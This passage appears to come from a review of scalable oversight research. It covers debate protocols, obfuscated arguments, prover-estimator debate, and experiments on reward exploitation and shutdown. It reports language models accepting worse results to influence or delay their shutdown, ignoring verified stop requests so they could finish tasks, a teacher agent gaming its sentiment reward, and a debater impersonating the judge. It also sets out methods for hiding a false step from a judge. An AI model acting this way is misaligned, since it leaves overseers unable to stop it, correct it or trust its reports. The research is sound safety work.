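Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In the puzzle about ice with an air bubble, one dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. Displacing more water would cause a spill if "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, but their combined displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest one had only 250 characters to explain the trick to someone who didn't know the subject.

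The solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever part is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Since nobody can copy a person, human debaters went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, or called in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

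In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs. Alice can't write out such a proof, and even one stage of it may be too long to describe in a debate. But a copy of Alice that must answer questions about any line, without knowing which one Bob is attacking, is in effect committed to the whole proof. Bob can then use unlimited computing power to look for the wrong line.

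### How to hide an error from yourself

Barnes ran into a remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes knew that the argument was wrong but couldn't find the error, so under the rules the judge should accept it.

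Barnes and Christiano later gave a general recipe for such arguments, which they call obfuscated:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if people accepted it.
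4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this for the new claims.

A dishonest debater can make a false argument without knowing where its error is. Suppose the answer F is false, and A is a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way to get four claims, exactly one of which is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are just over a million claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every round will find it about once in a million debates.

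Counting problems, such as the one about primes, have the same weakness if the debaters can only estimate. Suppose Alice's total for a huge range is 16 too high. Alice estimates the count in each half and adds half of the discrepancy to each, making each about 8 too high on average. Bob's estimates are no better than Alice's, so Bob has to pick a half at random. After four halvings, the average excess is 1, and after ten it is 1/64. If the estimates are good enough, Alice's figure will probably be right by the time the range is small enough to count exactly, and Bob will lose.

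### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Nobody has published the primes, but fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says that a test shows RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the test works if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which side of X the smaller prime is on could factor the number with about a thousand such questions. An honest debater who can't factor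 it can therefore only say that one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must also contain a mistake, without saying where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number. If nobody can find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that amount to "you can't find it, so it isn't there". A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, which would probably work for a proof this short. But the example is only a simple model of cases where both arguments are long and neither is so obviously suspicious. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs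 for years.

### Why the judge can't tell them apart

In a hard case, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound. The other debater says it contains a mistake but can't find it. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. If one step in a million were false, checking 300 steps at random would expose the argument about 0.03% of the time.

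Barnes and Christiano found no other warning signs they trusted for identifying obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect the debater's real reasons for believing anything, but an honest expert who solved the problem by intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson. Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, can be long and fail if one step is wrong. One honest argument about physics had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

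The judge could avoid this problem if the honest debater could show that the opponent would easily find any mistake in the argument. This is possible with RSA-2048. In other cases, the honest debater may not know whether mistakes would be easy to find, or may know only from having seen many similar problems.

### What limited debaters can prove

The judge can still trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for the debaters to search completely, and those that fail only if many of their steps are wrong. For example, if overturning the conclusion takes errors in 1% of the steps, checking 300 random steps finds at least one of those errors about 95% of the time.

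Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only what is in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, Merlin provides a single proof, and Arthur, who has limited time, can toss coins to decide what to check. Barnes explained the connection in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). If Bob, the second debater, can only guess which claim to attack, the judge could choose one at random instead, so Bob adds nothing. This is clearest when a single bad step ruins the argument. Barnes was less sure about arguments with several independent ways to succeed, and said that the team might not have got all the proofs right.

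*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that ranks safety proposals by complexity class, also warned that debate reaches a smaller class without optimal play. In practice, experts know far more than they can prove to a layperson. An experienced physicist may see at once that a problem is easier to solve with energy than with forces, because that has worked before. A model may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, it would have to go back over all that training data, which it no longer retains in detail.

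Christiano and Barnes therefore looked for another way to check such knowledge, and called their approach imitative generalisation. For example, a computer could search for written instructions that help people label pictures of dogs correctly, while other people judge whether the instructions are plausible. The judges would accept "a husky looks like a wolf" but reject "a husky is a picture with snow in it". Barnes told Filan that this seemed like the right direction but that nobody had a version that would work in practice.

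### What watching people added

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail where the best play takes too much computation, but this could have applied only to special cases, such as factoring. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could often construct obfuscated arguments in ordinary language and, as far as they could tell, could do so for every physics question they had been studying. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) take this as a sign that some debates may naturally drift towards obfuscation, and they propose new debate rules to deal with the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

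The evidence for this is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and found them convincing, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. An experiment could give physicists honest and obfuscated arguments of the same length, and count how often they can tell which is which and locate the false step. Barnes thought that a reassuring result would not settle much, because people rarely argue in this way, whereas a model trained on debates could become very good at it.

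One reader suggested getting around the problem by having the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may be only a feeling that the approach is messy, which is hard to defend to a layperson. Another reader suggested that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported claims. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debates in practice, but it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down, and so to problems in the complexity class MA.

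A more common objection is that debate trains AI systems to be persuasive instead of truthful. Barnes suggested keeping statements short and having monitors watch for manipulative rhetoric. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem because they contain no rhetorical tricks and would defeat even a perfectly careful judge.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to better understand iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to an AI model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the model working together, and repeat the process. In theory, this also reaches PSPACE.

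Barnes argues that amplification has the same weakness. A person or model may split a question into parts that look reasonable but that the model can't answer. The final answer is then wrong, and nobody can tell this split from a good one without going through the whole tree of subquestions. If that is right, switching from debate to amplification doesn't avoid the problem. The argument is only a sketch, but it is plausible because the two methods are similar.

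Researchers also studied debate because it was easier to test than amplification. Testing amplification on a tree of 30 questions would require 30 people who each see only their own part, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. Barnes doubted that developers would ever use debate to train AI systems, and saw it mainly as an easier way to find problems that the two methods share.

### Changing the rules until something doesn't give

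Barnes told Filan that, in one sense, the detailed rules hardly mattered. Their purpose was to separate problems that come from a particular set of rules from problems that any set would have. Evasion and looping stopped being problems once the team wrote a rule against them. The team found no rule that helped with obfuscated arguments, so they started to suspect the assumption of unlimited computing power instead.

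This is a reasonable way to look for deep problems, but failing to find a rule doesn't prove that none exists. Barnes and Christiano said only that they had no fix, and prover-estimator debate has since shown that new rules can help under certain conditions. The more reliable lesson is about the original theorem, whose proof needs a debater who can find any error. Everyone knew that real debaters can't, but debates about melting ice between people of ordinary ability showed how often that might matter.

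## Prover-estimator debate: a formal answer and its assumptions

The debates between people left a problem that no rule seemed to fix. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras turned it into a mathematical question by asking which rules would let an honest debater win without far more computing power than a dishonest one.

### Writing out the whole argument

A good protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that a debater who honestly defends a true claim wins, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater who defends a false claim loses to an opponent who plays well.

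Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, has both. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Answering means finding studies, discarding those with clear flaws and doing the statistics. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including the answer she expects a person to give wherever it calls for human judgement.
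2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not depend on the length of the argument. If people's judgements vary, Alice states the probability of a "yes", and Bob can dispute that probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem for this case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

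The first step is the hard one, because Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, points out that such an argument could be too long to produce if the model relies on a rule of thumb from its training.

Alice can shorten her argument by writing out only the part that Bob disputes, but this lets her hide an error from both of them again. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps, but if Alice expands only the step that Bob challenges, she writes 2,000. This works only if Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps to challenge.

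### Probabilities instead of challenges

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for each possible answer. Alice earns a small amount in proportion to the probability Bob gave hers.
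2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on one another, so Bob can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. The subclaims' probabilities imply a probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she earns an amount proportional to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
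5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it for larger payments.
6. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim. Alice earns or loses the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she predicted its direction.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The payoffs grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when she catches Bob in an error.

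Suppose Alice correctly says that caffeine helps students learn. Both debaters accept that the majority of five studies settles the question, and four of the five support her. The debate has one round of subclaims before the judge decides, and ρ is 2, so the payments are multiplied by 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice's average earnings depend on what Bob does.

| Bob's estimates | Starting payment | Consistency payment | Payment after the verdict | Total |
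|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the claim, then correct for the studies | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, then 60% for each of the four studies | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the second row, Bob's figures for the studies imply that the claim is certain, which contradicts the earlier 20%. In the third row, Bob avoids the contradiction by claiming an 80% chance that two of the four supporting studies are wrong. This makes each of the four studies 60% likely to be right, and Alice earns 0.40 when the judge confirms one. Bob loses less by telling the truth from the start.

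### Why hiding an error stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is true. One step is false. Both debaters know that the claim is false, as in the RSA-2048 example, but neither can tell which step is wrong. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess the false step and would succeed one time in 100.

Under the new rules, Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice earns nothing at the start, and nothing in the consistency check because Bob's figures agree. If she picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Her average is also zero if she says that 99% is too high. She doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't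 improve on Bob's estimate.

But Bob could say the same things about an honest argument in which all 100 steps are true. With the payments from the caffeine example, Alice would earn only 0.01 when the judge confirmed a step, compared with 0.25 if Bob had told the truth, and Bob would gain by lying. The protocol therefore needs a condition on honest arguments.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The condition is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε from its correct value changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In the caffeine example, Bob had to change the probabilities for four studies by 0.4 each to move the conclusion's probability by 0.8, so ρ is 2.

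*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 99 published papers, where a claim counts as true if most of them are correct and support it. If 66 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4, and the argument is stable. If only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough, and ρ is 50. An argument of 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100.

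Requiring stability is reasonable when the evidence depends on fuzzy human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to sensitivity analyses in which scientists drop one study at a time to see whether their conclusion still holds. But some good arguments are naturally unstable. One reader's example is inferring the sex of the largest person alive from the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman. When that chance is near 50%, a tiny change in it flips the answer.

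Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe how to make arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three copied the same source, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a false conclusion can look well supported. The protocol doesn't check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

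### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of rounds before the judge's verdict. The theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can break a question down in a ρ-stable way and answer every subclaim correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings over all questions to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

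In the caffeine example, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/4. Alice earns at least 0.25 if she is always right, and at most 0.20 + η if she is right 80% of the time. If η is small enough, training Alice to earn more also trains her to be right more often. If she can't find stable arguments, her earnings stay low, so developers can see from them that training hasn't worked. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint.

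The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so Alice can still get away with some false answers. Bob must also be larger than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims in a round. Even a factor of 2^(2q) is about a million when q is 10. Reducing η also increases the size Bob needs.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to build one. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports misaligned incentives in a trial with language models. The theorem also lets Bob respond to a fixed Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several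 times for each update to Alice.

Bob must also be able to use what Alice knows. The proof therefore lets Bob run copies of Alice, which is plausible if both are the same model. A much stronger Alice could take the debate in directions Bob can't follow.

### How much this settles

Barnes, who had found the obfuscated-arguments problem, was impressed by the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. Barnes also thought the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading.

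One reply was that obfuscated arguments now threaten only completeness, meaning that they may stop an honest debater from winning but no longer let a dishonest one win. Most people who worried about the problem had not known this, so the result should be a significant update for them. Barnes answered that obfuscation had always been a completeness problem. The original post was about how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

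Barnes is right about those examples. The honest physics argument has around 30 claims and would fail if any one of them were wrong, so a Bob who spread his doubt evenly across them could leave Alice with almost no reward. But prover-estimator debate does more than having a judge ignore suspicious arguments would. It rewards an honest Alice for any stable argument, even one too long for anybody to read, and the judge doesn't have to decide which arguments look suspicious.

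The practical value of the protocol therefore depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes accepts that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But a model might learn to translate a language from text in that language alone, and it is hard to see what compact argument it could give for a translation. Another participant suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence of that.

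### Testing whether the prover can solve the subclaims

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an older idea that doesn't require stability. Bob challenges Alice to solve a problem that resembles her subclaims but whose answer he secretly knows.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know that a large number has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges. Bob multiplies two primes and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate which ranges contain the product's factors. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably can't have checked the original ranges either.

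This works only if Bob can make up a problem together with its answer, and if Alice can't distinguish it from the problems in the debate. This is hard for some problems. For example, it is hard to find an input to a cryptographic hash function that gives a particular output. If every problem uses the same output, Bob is no better at finding an input than Alice. But if the output can vary, Bob can choose an input, compute its output and ask Alice to find the input.

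A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". To count that against Alice, the judge would have to know that the two problems are about equally hard, and nobody has found a useful way to formalise this.

The discussion of the post raises two other possibilities. Obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances a judge can recognise, because the chance of error has to be spread over many subclaims. This is easy in factoring but may not be in other subjects. The judge could also give Bob more computing time and see whether the outcome changes. This might work for questions such as "what is the best plan?", where more effort steadily improves the answer, but it doesn't work for factoring, where a debater learns almost nothing until they find the factor.

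### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have since simplified the protocol. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for her argument, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

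Alice cites 66 of 99 papers as support for a claim. If she is lying about the claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so a random pick finds a bad one at least about 26% of the time. In general, Bob finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so over d rounds he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is at least 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions catch the lie 99% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements.

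This removes several weaknesses of the 2025 theorem. The guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't have to estimate whether any of them is true. But the condition on honest arguments is unchanged.

Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If every part of the argument has a ρ of at least 4, 50 or 99, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to 4^d, 50^d or 99^d. Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim, all of which must be true. To be right 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.8 × 99³ (about 776,000) answers, including Bob's predictions of what the judge would say. Even the best protocol therefore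 saves little compared with judging every subclaim in such an argument.

Replacing debate with a single prover may not remove the need for stability. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they design proofs that need only one model. According to Li, Xun and colleagues, these proofs work only if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, which is a special case of stability, or if the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. People's judgements about whether a study is flawed are unlikely to have that structure.

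### Where the difficulty went

Prover-estimator debate removes the advantage that obfuscation gave a dishonest debater, but the rest of the problem remains in its assumption that true claims have stable arguments. The lower bound shows that this limitation extends beyond this protocol. If a conclusion depends on each of a million judgements, and the debaters have no information about where an error might be, someone has to check most of those judgements.

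The new rules are still an improvement. If the assumption fails, an honest Alice can't earn her reward and developers notice that training isn't working, whereas under the old rules they might have unknowingly rewarded false answers. Developers can often use a proof checker instead of debate for mathematical proofs, where every step matters, but they have no such substitute for a long verbal argument about whether a plan is safe.

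Developers who make arguments stable by majority vote lose some of this protection and have to trust that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the evidence isn't independent, the protocol may reward a false answer. The protocol also assumes that the human verdicts at the bottom are correct. If people tend to believe optimistic claims, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this, and Bob loses if he gives accurate probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters can disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript.

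The lower bound doesn't cover the case where Bob knows something about where errors are likely to be. A physicist who reads a bad argument often senses which part to distrust before finding the mistake, and the black-box model leaves out this knowledge. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters have it. Such a protocol could accept a long and delicate argument if the debaters would have found any flaw, and reject it if they would have had to guess.

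## Experiments with trained systems

Researchers found most of the failures so far through calculations on paper or debates between people. They have also trained systems under several of these schemes and checked whether the predicted problems appear.

### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy that a strong optimiser could exploit.

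| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy | What the designer wants | What a proxy maximiser learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | Stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trap the ball |

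Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained networks to imitate only the highest-ranked ones, with cutoffs from the top half down to the top 1%. For comparison, another network imitated all the demonstrations.

The quantilizers did better than the proxy maximiser in all three games, although no theorem guaranteed this. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, while those with a larger q were not much better than the imitator. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this overstates the results because imitation was one of the baselines.

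Contrary to the theory's prediction, quantilization worked best in Hopper, where its guarantee did not apply. The guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits, which exists only in Video Pinball, whose proxy omits just a penalty. Carey's explanation is that the Hopper demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better than average by the true measure.

This is a weak test of the theorem, because the networks only approximated quantilizers. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't reliably raise even the proxy score. Average scores over five training runs also can't measure how much more often rare, severe harms occur, which is what the theorem limits. The trial does show that imitating only the highest-scoring demonstrations can work worse than imitating all of them.

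### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Language model developers adopted KL penalties instead of quantilizers, and Cohen and colleagues tested this approach in 2024. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's starting policy. Another model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

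Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on every token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, a small penalty didn't change its behavior, and a large one stopped it from learning. They instead gave the agent a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model scored as a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but kept the student silent less reliably.

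The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the budget. The theorem about KL budgets relies on the same effect. With the same total budget, empty turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

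They also doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats away from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it picked the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

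A silent teacher is harmless, and sentiment is such a crude proxy that some exploitation was likely. The trial's results come from six runs, because Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had earned much less reward. They show how a well-optimised agent can use its budget, but not how often training produces one. In the 2026 study of reasoning models as judges, no penalty weight tested prevented exploitation, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to this set-up.

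### Training agents not to care when they stop

Thornley proposed solving the shutdown problem with an agent that has no preference between short and long runs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) tried a way of training this lack of preference into simple agents that move around a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

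In the grid, the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same level 32 times. Its reward depends on how close it comes to the best possible score for the length of run it chose, so a perfect short run initially earns the same reward as a perfect long one. Each time the agent repeats a length, the reward for that length shrinks relative to the other. The agent does best if it picks a length at random and then collects as much as it can in that time.

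The researchers measure neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an agent that picks each of two lengths half the time. On new levels, conventionally trained agents scored 0, and agents trained for neutrality scored about 0.75. The neutral agents also collected 11% to 17% more of what was available for the length they chose. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from overfitting to the training levels.

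The results for language models have changed since the first version. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported near-maximum neutrality. In a later abstract, they reported that training had cut the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. In October, they announced that the order of the options in the prompts had partly caused some of their earlier results. They reran the experiments with bigger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

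One question in the new test asks the model to summarise a legal case. The model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with a summary scoring 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, which would allow a score of 9. It can also spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 for an early shutdown and 7 for a late one.

- Leave shutdown alone: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1
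- Write the script: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5

A model that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral model doesn't, because the script makes the summary worse no matter when shutdown comes. The October version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often each model accepted a worse result to influence its shutdown, in this test and in a second one where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

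| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, neutrality training | Small-gain test, conventional training | Small-gain test, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training did more than add randomness. Randomness would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% in the small-gain test. The trained models also still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both their expected score and their score at each shutdown time.

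The trained models still gave something up to influence their shutdown in 66% to 93% of their answers on the main test. They scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on questions like those in training, so most of what they learned didn't carry over to a setting where chance helps decide when they stop, which is more like deployment.

The questions were also hypothetical. Each model wrote down a decision but faced no real shutdown. The researchers haven't yet measured how much neutral agents achieve when they can't control how long they run, so Hudson's objection is still untested. He argues that such agents may bet everything on running for a long time, even when that is very unlikely.

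### Whether models stop when told to

*ShutdownMod* tests obedience more directly, by inserting a request to stop into the record of a task already under way. The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two benchmarks of software and command-line work and a set of real conversations with developers. The models could ask to have the request's signature checked to find out whether it came from their trusted operator.

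The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developer conversations. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a further test, they hid a stop request in data the model was reading, and the model was supposed to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

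| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

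Much of the apparent resistance in the second column may therefore be sensible caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it complied with every request it could verify and obeyed only one hidden request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored an unsigned request, but it also obeyed most of the hidden ones.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developer conversations came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a warning about its token budget included an order to stop, Kimi K3 decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 1.6% of tests near the start of a task and 6.1% of those near the end.

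Four of the seven models stopped every time in the developer conversations. Outside judges found these tests harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark ones, which makes it less likely that the models complied only because they detected an evaluation.

The better models did well on obedience in these tests, but obedience is only the first of the five desiderata that Soares and colleagues set out, and the easiest for utility indifference to meet. The models chose after the request had arrived, so they had no chance to keep people from making it, to provoke it, or to build other software that would ignore it.

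### Debates between language models

Before 2025, experiments on debate gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so some of the gain probably came from passing information to the judge. When the judge could see everything, the gains were small or absent.

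Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which a weaker model judges a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. They compared debate with consultancy, where the stronger model defends its answer and no critic replies. Debate made the judge more accurate for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

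These models argued but were not trained on the outcome. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate at Google DeepMind. The model plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The training does not use the correct answers.

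Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more valuable than the modestly higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

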